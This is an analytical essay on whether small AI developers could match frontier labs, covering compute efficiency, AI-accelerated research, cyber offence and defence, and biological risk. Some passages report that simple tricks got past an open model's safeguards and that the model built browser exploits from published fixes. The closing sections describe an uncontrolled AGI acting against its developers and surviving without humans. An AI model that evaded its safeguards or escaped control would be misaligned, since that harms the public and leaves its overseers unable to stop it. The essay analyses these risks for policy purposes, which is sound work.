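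The data end before most of the progress in reasoning models. Mertens and colleagues left these models out because they couldn't count the compute the models use while answering. The Claude models of 2026 fit the finding less well because most of them took so little compute to train.

### Why cheaper training can raise spending

One might expect companies to spend less once training becomes more efficient. When DeepSeek's cheap models appeared in early 2025, many commentators predicted falling demand for chips. Epoch AI argued for the opposite, using a concept from economics called the elasticity of substitution. It measures how readily buyers switch to something, in this case from human labour to AI, when its relative price falls. In the standard textbook version:

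spending on AI ÷ spending on everything else = constant × price^(1 − elasticity)

A tenfold fall in price makes AI's spending ratio ten times larger if the elasticity is 2, but cuts it to about a third of its original value if the elasticity is 0.5. Total spending rises only if the quantity bought grows by a larger factor than the price falls.

The economist William Nordhaus found that the price of a computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. As computing got cheaper, the share of the American economy spent on computers rose to about 1% in 2000, then declined after the dot-com crash, perhaps because most people who wanted a computer had one. Epoch AI expects demand for AI to take longer to saturate if AI can replace workers, because wages make up about 60% of the economy and computing hardware only about 0.6%. The performance effect is another reason to spend, since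 a better method makes the largest possible training run more rewarding. Distillation adds less to this incentive, because it mostly makes existing abilities cheaper to copy.

Epoch AI also points out that spending on AI computing rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving quickly. Efficiency gains therefore don't always reduce spending, but this doesn't show that they caused the increase. Investors may have had other reasons, such as the success of ChatGPT. For small developers, the cause matters less than who does the spending. In the thousand-to-one example, a leader that responds to better algorithms by multiplying its budget by ten adds another ten points to its lead. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, this also adds another year to the follower's delay.

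### What secrecy does to the delay

Pilz and colleagues' model assumes that every developer gets each improvement immediately, but leading companies have become much less willing to publish. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of these for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues expected unpublished methods to spread mainly through leaks, employees changing jobs and independent discovery. Some large companies also design their own chips, which they can use sooner and more cheaply than their customers.

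Suppose that the leader's efficiency improves tenfold a year and that every method reaches the follower a year late. The follower then stays four years behind instead of three. Keeping some methods secret permanently hurts the follower much more. If half of the leader's progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, never reaches the follower, the follower's efficiency improves only 3.2-fold a year. It then needs six years to reach the leader's present capability, and the gap widens by five points every year.

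Mertens and colleagues found that Microsoft's models were about 60 times as compute-efficient as those of small developers, and DeepSeek's 2.3 times. This "secret sauce" includes good data and the use of stronger models as teachers, so it isn't all secret algorithms. It mattered more for making small models efficient than for advancing the frontier. Since 2024, open-weight models have matched closed ones within two to ten months, which suggests that the most important methods become known or that other companies find substitutes. But the companies that catch up so quickly have far more money than a small developer.

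### AI that speeds up its makers' research

In 2023, Pilz and colleagues suggested that leading developers might use their own models as automated researchers to extend their lead. There is now some evidence that this has begun. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

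Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports an estimate that progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration is even less certain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

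Outsiders can't check much of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions weaken the public case for the finding, but they also show that Anthropic thinks it knows things that would help its competitors.

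A doubling of overall progress would imply a much larger boost to the researchers themselves. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the steps:

1. Progress comes from both better methods and more training compute. If only the methods speed up, they must improve two to three times as fast to double the total.
2. Finding methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times.
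3. The easiest ideas run out sooner when research goes faster, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour still, perhaps ten times as much.

Anthropic's staff informally put the boost at about twelvefold, close to Cotra's result. Both estimates are uncertain because Cotra's depends on a very simple model and people are poor judges of their own productivity.

Suppose efficiency at a company like this starts improving ninefold a year instead of threefold, while everyone else stays at threefold. After two years, the leader's effective compute is 9,000 times the follower's instead of 1,000 times, and the follower's delay has grown from 6.3 years to 8.3.

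Developers behind the leader could also make progress, because anyone can pay to use the models that leaders release. In Cotra's simple model, ten times as much labour makes the search for methods about three times faster, whether a developer has many chips or few. The leader's exclusive advantages are then early access to its own models and a budget that can keep thousands of agents working. A small developer that rents an older model could get much of the same proportional boost, but it would start from a far lower level and couldn't use any discoveries the leader kept secret.

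It is also unclear whether other large developers are speeding up. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not accelerated significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that the following month the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called the use of AI to help build newer AI a major factor in its growing capabilities.

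The two accounts can both be true if AI does a large share of the work but progress still depends on how fast people can check it. The October report deserves more weight because it was backed by figures, whereas Kavukcuoglu was describing a company with a quick succession of new models to promote. The report suggests that a large developer can hand most of its programming to AI without increasing its lead over rivals any faster than before.

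## Could a small team find a new method first?

A small team would be in a very different position if it discovered a much cheaper way to train AI before anyone else. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes says he expects a discovery like this. He argues that human intelligence comes from a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has found yet. He thinks training an AGI with it would take very little compute, and that getting from its first impressive results to superhuman ability would take little further work. Critics challenged all of these claims in the essay's comments, and Byrnes responded to many of their objections.

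### How simple is the brain's method?

Besides the uniform structure of the cortex and the small size of the genome, Byrnes points to how much one brain design can learn. A person can learn industrial design, or how to steer an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot, without anyone redesigning their brain. Byrnes thinks language models lack this ability and that companies make up for it with huge amounts of compute and engineering. As an example, he says the models can't found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help.

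One commenter suggested that the brain might combine about 20 separate innovations, which would easily fit in the genome. Evolution keeps small changes that help, so each innovation probably made animals a little smarter on its own. Researchers who found them one at a time would then build gradually better systems, and competitors would have time to notice. Another commenter compared the brain to a modern steam engine. Engineers developed it from cruder engines that worked, but someone who copies it part by part may have nothing that runs until the last part is in place.

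Researchers may also have much of the algorithm already. A commenter cited the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who believes that today's neural networks capture much of how the cortex works. Another commenter thought the missing pieces were more likely to be in other parts of the brain, in which case AGI might be a language model with some additions. Byrnes replied that AI researchers already know the methods those parts use, such as learning from rewards, and apply them where they help. If he is wrong, the companies that own the best language models are best placed to make the additions.

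### Why hasn't anyone found it?

Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies seldom appear long after they became possible, but he gives exceptions, including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproved when he wrote, despite a $1 million prize. He argues that, as with causal inference, the answer could be simple and still take a long time to find.

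Several designs meant to replace the Transformer, including Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM, perform about as well as it does, but none clearly beats it. One commenter inferred that they all share a bottleneck and that most progress comes from scale. Another replied that the bottleneck might come from the general approach they share. These networks all learn mainly by predicting text, so their similar results are weak evidence about systems that learn in some other way. The results are still a bad sign for a small team hoping for a large gain from a new network design alone.

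Language models could also reach AGI before anyone finds an alternative. Byrnes says they never will, but doesn't argue for this in the essay. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to the essay at length, gives about a 65% chance that language models will be the main route to AGI if it arrives before 2035. He says he hasn't thought the number through, but finds it hard to imagine going below 30% or above 90%.

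One commenter saw no reason to expect a better method within ten years if language models stall, since neuroscientists have been studying the brain for so long. The reply was that researchers have only recently been able to afford the right experiments. A training run with roughly as much computation as a human lifetime now costs about $200,000, so many more groups can try ideas at that scale.

### Would the first version be cheap?

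Byrnes expects the new method to need a thousandth of the compute that went into language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2×10²⁵ FLOP to train, so a thousandth would be about 2×10²² FLOP, which would cost $13,000 at the 2025 rate. Greenblatt objects that the first working version would be far less efficient than the finished one. He expects somebody with a much bigger cluster to train a cruder version that can already do much of the work of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU.

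Whether a small developer could afford to train the first version depends heavily on the size of this inefficiency. If that version needed ten times as much compute as Byrnes expects, it would cost $130,000, which a university group could pay. At a thousand times as much, it would cost $13 million, and large companies could train it first.

Crude versions might also be profitable, especially in combination with language models, and would then attract investors and competitors. Christiano expects this pattern with any valuable technology. Byrnes replies that a brain-like method would have almost no useful crude versions. Language models became useful quickly because they imitate human text, whereas a brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did in chess. Language models can also do so much already that few people would notice a new system until it did something these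 models couldn't. Byrnes thinks that by then the system would be only 0 to 30 person-years of research, and at most two years, away from superintelligence. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, estimates that crossing the same gap would take millions of person-years of work.

Greenblatt answers that developers could add imitation to a brain-like method and get useful results earlier. Byrnes doubts that this would help, because a person who hears a confusing remark asks what it means, and would learn less if their brain made them repeat it instead. But DeepMind combined the two approaches in Go. Its original AlphaGo began by imitating human games and was already a very strong player before the company built a version that learned entirely from scratch. Greenblatt also estimates that a program like AlphaZero needs 30 to 300 times more compute to get from the level of a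 skilled player to far beyond the best human, so a small team might be able to afford enough compute to reach the first level but not the second.

They also disagree about how many small improvements a new method would need. Greenblatt expects a long series of them, as with language models. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that even language models had fewer than people think. Apart from the Transformer and the correction that came with Chinchilla, he estimates that better learning algorithms have made training less than ten times as efficient since 2018. He then splits the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 into rough guesses:

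6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (code tuned to the hardware) × 8 (better data) = 600

Byrnes argues that a brain-like method wouldn't depend on collections of text and that its training runs would be cheap enough for researchers to test improvements quickly. He stresses that he has never trained a language model and that one case is weak evidence. His figures also leave out changes that he couldn't express as efficiency, such as training models to reason. If a new method needed several advances of that kind before it was useful, 30 person-years would be too few.

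Greenblatt gives about a 3% chance that a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s will take a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. The chance that a small developer finds an important new method must be higher, because a developer with $10 million could rent over a thousand chips and take longer than two weeks. Greenblatt also gives a 10% chance that, before AI can fully automate AI research, a developer of any size will make a sudden jump worth at least two years of normal progress.

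### What past discoveries cost

The cost of earlier discoveries gives some idea of whether a small team could afford to search for a new method. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the compute used in all the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it. The table lists some examples, priced at the 2025 rate.

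| Innovation | Where it came from | FLOP | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way to split text into tokens (2015) | University | 9×10¹⁸ | $6 |
| Transformer (2017) | Google | 4×10¹⁹ | $27 |
| AdamW, an optimizer (2017) | University | 1.8×10¹⁹ | $12 |
| FlashAttention, which speeds up Transformers (2022) | University | 6.2×10²⁰ | $410 |
| Chinchilla's rule for dividing compute (2022) | DeepMind | 1.05×10²³ | $70,000 |
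| Multi-head latent attention, which saves memory (2024) | DeepSeek | 1.6×10²³ | $104,000 |
| Predicting several tokens at once (2024) | Meta | 3.9×10²³ | $257,000 |

The last of these is the most expensive on the list. Another ten cost between $44,000 and $116,000 each, and 16 cost less than $7,000. The other nine took almost no operations, although some briefly needed hundreds of chips. Google's researchers developed the Transformer on a single machine with eight chips. Barnett calculates that about half of the innovations would have been possible under a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute, or under a limit of eight H100s.

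Yet 29 of the 36 innovations came from companies and only seven from universities. Developers tend to cite their own work, which exaggerates the difference. DeepSeek, for example, produced five of the 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3. But the experiments were too cheap for cost to be the main reason companies made most of the discoveries. Companies also had more of the researchers and could see which problems arose in large training runs.

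Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the full cost was higher, perhaps much higher. Prime Intellect's two-week project beat the human result in one version of the nanoGPT speedrun. Its agents used 14,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $56,000 at $3.99 each, to cut training steps by 2% for a very small model.

The cost of discovery is also rising. Among innovations that needed a measurable amount of compute, the total used to develop each one grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips became cheaper. If the trend continues, the median innovation will need 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, which costs $670,000 at 2025 prices. A start-up could still pay for that, but it would take most of a $1 million academic budget. The trend describes improvements to language models, though, and early work on a different kind of AI might need only small experiments.

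Cheap experiments have already led to one method that large developers adopted. A contributor to the speedrun invented Muon, an optimizer, for a model with 124 million parameters. According to METR, Z.ai later used it to train GLM-4.5, and Moonshot to train Kimi K2. METR also found that a third of the speedrun's records since January 2025 used newly invented ideas, while Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records.

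### Research by rented AI

Small teams have fewer people as well as fewer chips, but AI agents can now do part of the work. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Karpathy's agents ran 700 experiments in two days in March 2026. Agents built by specialised teams are credited in four speedrun records. One of these agents, Station, found that the compiled program had been ignoring a setting, a mistake that people had missed for months.

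Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how well AI models choose experiments and learn from the results. They wrote eight research tasks on subjects such as selecting training text and pretraining language models. The model under test describes an experiment, a separate AI programmer carries it out on one H100, and the model plans the next experiment from the results. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of the chip's time. At least two human experts tried each task under the same conditions, and the best human attempt became the standard for comparison:

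compute multiplier = chip-hours the expert needed ÷ chip-hours the model needed for the same score

If a model takes 20 hours to reach a score that an expert reaches in 40, its multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average and the experts' cost $9,123, including their pay, so a small team could buy 32 attempts from the model for about the price of one from an expert. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results has doubled about every 15 months. Byrnes expects language models to help find a new method only as ordinary research software does, but a model that plans experiments more efficiently than experts already does more than that.

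The models did not invent anything fundamental. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model check 540 final submissions against the literature, and it found none with an entirely new component. About 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs also contained none. But neither did the human experts' submissions, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little for anyone. The tasks also had a clear score, which a search for a new kind of AI would lack. When the researchers hid the scoring rule in four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. TasteVal doesn't test whether a model can choose a problem worth working on, which may be the hardest part of finding a new method.

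Longer projects have produced larger improvements, again without a new method. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs by 18 models in August 2026 on the optimizer version of the speedrun. The agents started from a program that needed 3,290 training steps, had no internet access, and used eight chips for up to about nine days. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, reaching 2,726 steps and closing 82% of the gap to the human record of 2,600. At $3.99 per chip-hour, that run would cost about $6,700. Most models found similar ideas, but the best ones tested them more carefully.

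People can still be better value than AI agents on larger budgets. In a July comparison, METR (2026) estimated that human speedrun contributors need about $2,500 of work for each 1% improvement. Agents did better than that only on budgets of at most $3,000, and the weaker models achieved nothing. The strongest models in the comparison, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, are older than Opus 5.5, so the $3,000 limit has probably risen since.

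Large developers can run the same agents on far more chips, use stronger models that they haven't released, and pay for more thinking. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, its multiplier rose 1.38-fold and the cost rose 53%, though the gain in the multiplier was within the margin of error. Rented AI probably helps small teams most when one person has an unusual idea and nobody to test it. It makes a discovery by a small team more likely, but there is little reason to think it raises small teams' share of all discoveries.

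### Keeping the lead

A small team that found a much better method would have to keep it secret. Byrnes thinks the researchers closest to such a discovery are academics and hobbyists who publish their papers and code as they go. If they published the new method too, he expects tens of thousands of groups could soon train their own superintelligence. A large company could use the method on far more chips and hire away the people who understood it.

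The more work remained, the longer the team would have to keep the method secret. If it took 30 person-years, a team of 15 would need two years, the longest Byrnes expects. A company that learned of the method and put 300 people on it could in theory finish in five weeks, although research doesn't divide up that neatly. If only one person-year of work remained, the team of 15 could finish in less than a month, before most competitors had taken the discovery seriously.

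Low costs would make secrecy easier. Byrnes points out that a team with cheap training runs wouldn't need to impress investors or sell an early product, either of which would reveal that it had something valuable. Using AI agents could still put that secrecy at risk, because anything the team sends to a rented closed model passes through another company's servers. The team could instead run an open-weight model on its own chips, with somewhat worse results. In the speedrun experiment, the open-weight Kimi K3 closed 52% of the gap, while Fable 5 closed 82%.

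## Does danger depend on absolute capability or on the gap behind the leaders?

Most small developers will have systems weaker than the best of their time. Whether those systems are still dangerous depends on whether absolute capability (what a system can do) matters more than relative capability (how far it trails the leaders).

A start-up that stays three years behind the best models could still do far more harm in future, as those models improve. A developer with a thousandth of the leader's budget would be about that far behind if efficiency improved tenfold a year. Today the start-up would have something like GPT-4, which could do little serious damage. In December 2029, it would have the equivalent of today's best models. One of these, Claude Mythos Preview, has found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to Anthropic.

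That example suggests that absolute capability is the better measure, but the same capability can be less dangerous once others have stronger systems. A thief who had copied Mythos Preview in April 2026 could have exploited thousands of unpatched flaws. A start-up that trains an equally capable system in 2029 may find those flaws already fixed, because others used stronger systems to look for them first.

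### Stronger systems in the hands of defenders

People who take the relative view expect large developers and governments to find weaknesses first and repair them. Byrnes sums up their position in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* by saying that what matters is the balance of power between careless individuals and large, hopefully responsible organisations.

Pilz and colleagues describe how a leader could use its advantage to offer, for instance, security tools that detect and block attacks by weaker models, or programs that recognise disinformation. Even if the leader's model were no better than the attacker's, the leader could run many more copies. Its advantage would be larger against individuals than against a hostile state, whose models might be close to the frontier.

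Byrnes doubts that the leaders would protect everyone else, because they may fail to coordinate, the attacker may have an inherent advantage, or they may never try. He therefore judges the danger by absolute capability, and thinks that one or a few AGIs with von Neumann's scientific ability could probably arrange a deadly pandemic.

Pilz and colleagues share some of this doubt. Companies may have no commercial reason to build defences, so governments might have to pay for them. Some defences would also be hard to accept. A security system might need access to sensitive networks and permission to act without human approval, and protecting people from manipulation might mean reading their private messages.

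Both sides leave out how the required level of ability changes. A stronger system protects nobody just by existing. It helps only if somebody uses it to make attacks harder, which raises the ability an attacker needs. A simple sum shows when this works:

time exposed = time to notice the danger + time to build a defence + time to install it − delay before attackers have the capability

Suppose the first three steps take one, two and nine months, or a year in total. If a start-up is three years behind the leaders, defenders finish two years before it catches up. If somebody publishes a comparable model after five months, people are exposed for seven months. If no defence is possible, people are exposed indefinitely, however long the delay, so the danger depends only on absolute capability.

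Faster algorithmic progress gives defenders less time to prepare, even if the leader stays just as far ahead, because followers need less time to reach a capability the leader already has. If efficiency improved tenfold a year instead of threefold, defenders would have less than half as long.

### Using the delay

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", a term she introduced in 2025 in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. During this period, people can see from frontier models what attackers will soon be able to do, but most attackers can't do it yet.

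Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability. A government that wants to know how close anyone is to AGI can watch the few largest projects. A government that wants to stop novices from attacking the power grid has to restrict the same level of ability forever, while the cost of reaching it keeps falling. She compares the second task to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where they need less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch the mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The inspections would become more invasive and less effective.

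Toner would rather use the buffer to make attacks less harmful. For software, she suggests training the operators of power and water systems, building the newest AI into widely used security tools, and planning for recovery after a large attack. For biology, her examples include checking orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. She offers these as illustrations, since she isn't an expert in either field.

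Companies can lengthen the buffer by postponing the release of a dangerous model's weights, which Toner supports as a temporary measure. Better testing can also lengthen it by revealing the danger earlier. Pilz and colleagues expect the largest developers to encounter most dangerous capabilities first, but point out that a developer who doesn't test thoroughly may learn of one only after the public has the model. They want leading companies to share their findings with governments. Heim and Pilz add, in a shorter version of the argument (*What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*), that governments may sometimes need to limit irresponsible developers' access to compute to gain time.

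*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Bernardi and colleagues, treats adaptation as reducing the harm from a capability that has already spread to a given extent. Society can avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. Against attacks on a city's water supply, for example, a government could punish attackers, strengthen the control systems or keep emergency water in reserve. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to restricting capabilities. They use "resilience" to mean the capacity to keep adapting as new threats appear.

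These plans all need the buffer to last long enough. Toner warns that a new technique could suddenly make already-downloaded models much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. She also doubts that society could cope with several new threats within a few years, especially if AI were also disrupting the economy and international relations.

### A head start of less than five months

Software security has already provided a test. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of technology and security companies access to Mythos Preview instead of releasing it to everyone (Nolan, 2026). The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let them repair their software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

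Z.ai's GLM-5.3 ended the head start. Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that the company considered the model so capable that it held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tried it first. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues later wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had strong abilities of the same kind as Mythos Preview's. In their tests, simple tricks got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

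| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 partners start to get Mythos Preview | 0 |
| 2 June | Anthropic announces about 150 more organisations | 56 |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 | 129 |
| About 28 August | Anyone can download GLM-5.3 | about 143 |

The first partners therefore had about 143 days, and the organisations added in June had at most 87. Everyone else had to rely on those partners to find the flaws and on software makers to fix them.

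The lead may have lasted longer, because GLM-5.3 was probably not quite as good as Mythos Preview. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Counting back from late August gives January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared. Anthropic also had a newer model by then, Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations can use. In Z.ai's own comparison, reported by Baptista and Chen, GLM-5.3 was slightly better than Mythos 5 at finding known flaws, but scored 54.4% against 78.0% on turning flaws into working attacks. In a six-hour test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-building tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

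That remaining gap didn't protect people whose software was out of date. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox. Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's code before the finished update reaches users. The model used those changes to identify the flaws Mozilla was about to fix and build attacks on the version people were still using. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack took at most 48 hours and cost about $1,000 in computing, although the Firefox research as a whole cost over $100,000.

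Defenders had found and fixed these flaws first, as the relative view predicts, but the attacker learned from the fixes where to look. The delay that mattered became the few days between the publication of a fix and its arrival on a user's computer, not the five months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. Firefox now ships updates every week, which is still slower than an attack that takes two days to build.

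Strong defences still made a difference. Ament and colleagues spent around $100,000 on similar attacks against Google's Chrome browser and failed, though they warn that the attacks might succeed with better instructions or a newer model. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it.

October brought a wave of newly disclosed flaws in widely used software, which some people called "Black October". A few weeks earlier, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. His reason was that GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month without a disaster. By the end of October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by this but doubted that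 "fine" was the right word, because the people who respond to security breaches were overstretched and hackers were suspected of stealing billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. He expected a difficult and expensive change in how companies work with software, not a collapse of public infrastructure.

The mild outcome in September is evidence against the most pessimistic forecasts about spreading the capability, but it doesn't show what a release in April would have done. When GLM-5.3 appeared, defenders had already spent almost five months using a model at least about as good to find flaws. An attacker in April would have struck before defenders had done any of that work. We would therefore also expect a mild outcome in September if the head start had prevented serious harm.

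How much defenders benefit from a head start depends on how quickly they can change their systems. A company that runs its own website can install a fix the same day, while a hospital may keep using old equipment for years. Anthropic notes that much of the real damage in cybersecurity comes from publicly known flaws that people have fixed on only some devices. Attackers don't need a frontier model to exploit those flaws. Saxe makes a similar point about GLM-5.3's predecessor in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, arguing that criminals gain most from a model they can run privately to manage teams of hacking agents.

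Open models help defenders too. *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, published by The Next Web, describes how Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. For software, the relative view works well where defenders can fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. For everything else, a fixed and fairly modest level of ability is enough to do harm.

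### When a cure takes longer than a weapon

Defenders can't repair human bodies with a software update. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genome, but no regulator approved a fully tested vaccine until almost 11 months after the genome was published. A year after that, billions of people still hadn't had a dose. A more intelligent designer could have saved only days, because trials, manufacturing and distribution took nearly all the time. Better AI might shorten some of those stages, but it can't remove the need for factories and clinics.

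Designing a cure may also be harder than designing something harmful. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein-prediction model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model. So a leader could be years ahead in biology and still fail to protect people in time.

The leaders also might not be the first to develop a dangerous capability. General-purpose models need a lot of compute, but specialised biological models can be cheap to train. AlphaFold needed far less compute than GPT-3. It isn't a weapon, but a university group could afford to train a more dangerous model with the same amount of compute. If one did, there might be no large developer to give a warning beforehand.

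Toner thought the buffer for general-purpose models had already begun in 2025. OpenAI had just reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Open models have mostly trailed closed ones by two to ten months. If the same lag holds for biology, some downloadable models had probably reached that level by the end of 2025.

Once people can run such a model on their own machines, its maker can no longer see what they ask it. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* concludes that methods borrowed from nuclear inspections won't work for AI that helps with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Those inspections relied on tracking something physical. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that a nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium, and that controlling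 even that took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force.

A biological attacker also needs equipment, materials and practical laboratory skill. Companies that make DNA to order can refuse dangerous sequences, and this works just as well whether or not the customer has an excellent AI model. Stockpiled masks and cleaner indoor air would reduce the harm from a new virus. These defences don't require a lead in AI, but they take years to put in place. The danger in biology depends on whether the attacker's absolute capability is enough to get past them.

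### Markets and armies

In direct competition, such as financial trading, the outcome depends almost entirely on the gap behind the leader. A country with older military AI is at a similar disadvantage against an enemy with better systems and more of them. In these cases, the greater danger comes from the leader, which could use its advantage to dominate everyone else. Cheaper training for small developers does little to change that if the leader gets the same savings.

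Even in war, relative strength isn't always decisive, because a weak country can deter a strong one without matching it. North Korea has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States, but enough to do severe harm to a country that attacked it. If cheap AI gave a small group a comparable way of causing mass casualties, the group could threaten a state whose systems were better in every respect.

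Whether the gap matters for economic harm also depends on who is at risk. A rival AI company suffers when its model is worse than the leader's, but a translator or programmer loses work once a system is good enough and cheaper than a person, even if better systems exist. A trailing model may lower wages more than the leading one if it is much cheaper to run.

### An AGI that nobody controls

An AGI pursuing its own goals against its developers' wishes could choose among all these forms of attack. If it could also choose the timing and the target, it would look for where defence is slowest. A stronger AGI on the defenders' side would help only if its owners could control it, used it for protection, and acted before the weaker AGI did something irreversible.

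The first of these conditions may fail because, as Pilz and colleagues observe, leaders will struggle to use advanced systems for defence if those systems are difficult to control. A start-up's uncontrolled AGI would then add to a greater danger that the largest developers had already created. Toner says her argument for adaptation covers misuse by people but not uncontrolled systems, because humanity has no experience of adapting to machines more capable than itself.

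Caution among the leaders could make small developers more important. Suppose the largest companies conclude that they can't control an AGI and decide not to build one. Other people would keep improving efficiency, and eventually a developer with a much smaller budget could train the system that the leaders had refused to train. That developer would then be running a more capable system than the leaders, despite having fewer resources. Pilz and colleagues think this greatly increases the chance that someone will create an uncontrollable model.

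The harm an escaped AGI could do would also depend on how much computing power it needed. Byrnes imagines a single AGI server surviving a catastrophe that wiped out humanity, with a solar panel and one remote-controlled robot. The robot could build a second from salvaged car parts, and the two could build more. If controlling each robot took 10,000 high-end chips, this would be impossible, and an AGI that wanted to survive would need people to keep the power stations and chip factories running. An efficient AGI would lack that reason to keep them alive. In this scenario, the danger depends on whether the AGI passes a fixed threshold of efficiency, and the strength of other systems matters only if they are still there to intervene.

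### The vulnerable world

Some technology might be so destructive and so easy to use that being ahead would give no protection. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines that physicists had discovered a way for anyone to make a nuclear bomb from household materials. The great powers' much larger arsenals would not have protected their cities.

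Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation changes in certain ways. At present, no state can reliably stop small groups from secretly doing something it strongly opposes, and there is no world government to settle the most serious conflicts between states. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would use a catastrophic weapon even if they suffered for it themselves.

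The number of people with access is then crucial. If each of N people or groups independently has a probability p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one does is:

chance per year = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If p is one in 100,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance is 0.01% a year with ten large developers and 9.5% with 10,000 small ones. When Byrnes wrote about running AGI at home, people had bought about 130,000 RTX 4090 graphics cards, mostly for gaming. If each owner had the means, the chance would be 73% a year. The leader's capability isn't in the formula, so it could matter only by lowering p, for instance by helping the police discover plots. To keep the chance from rising, p would have to fall as fast as N rose.

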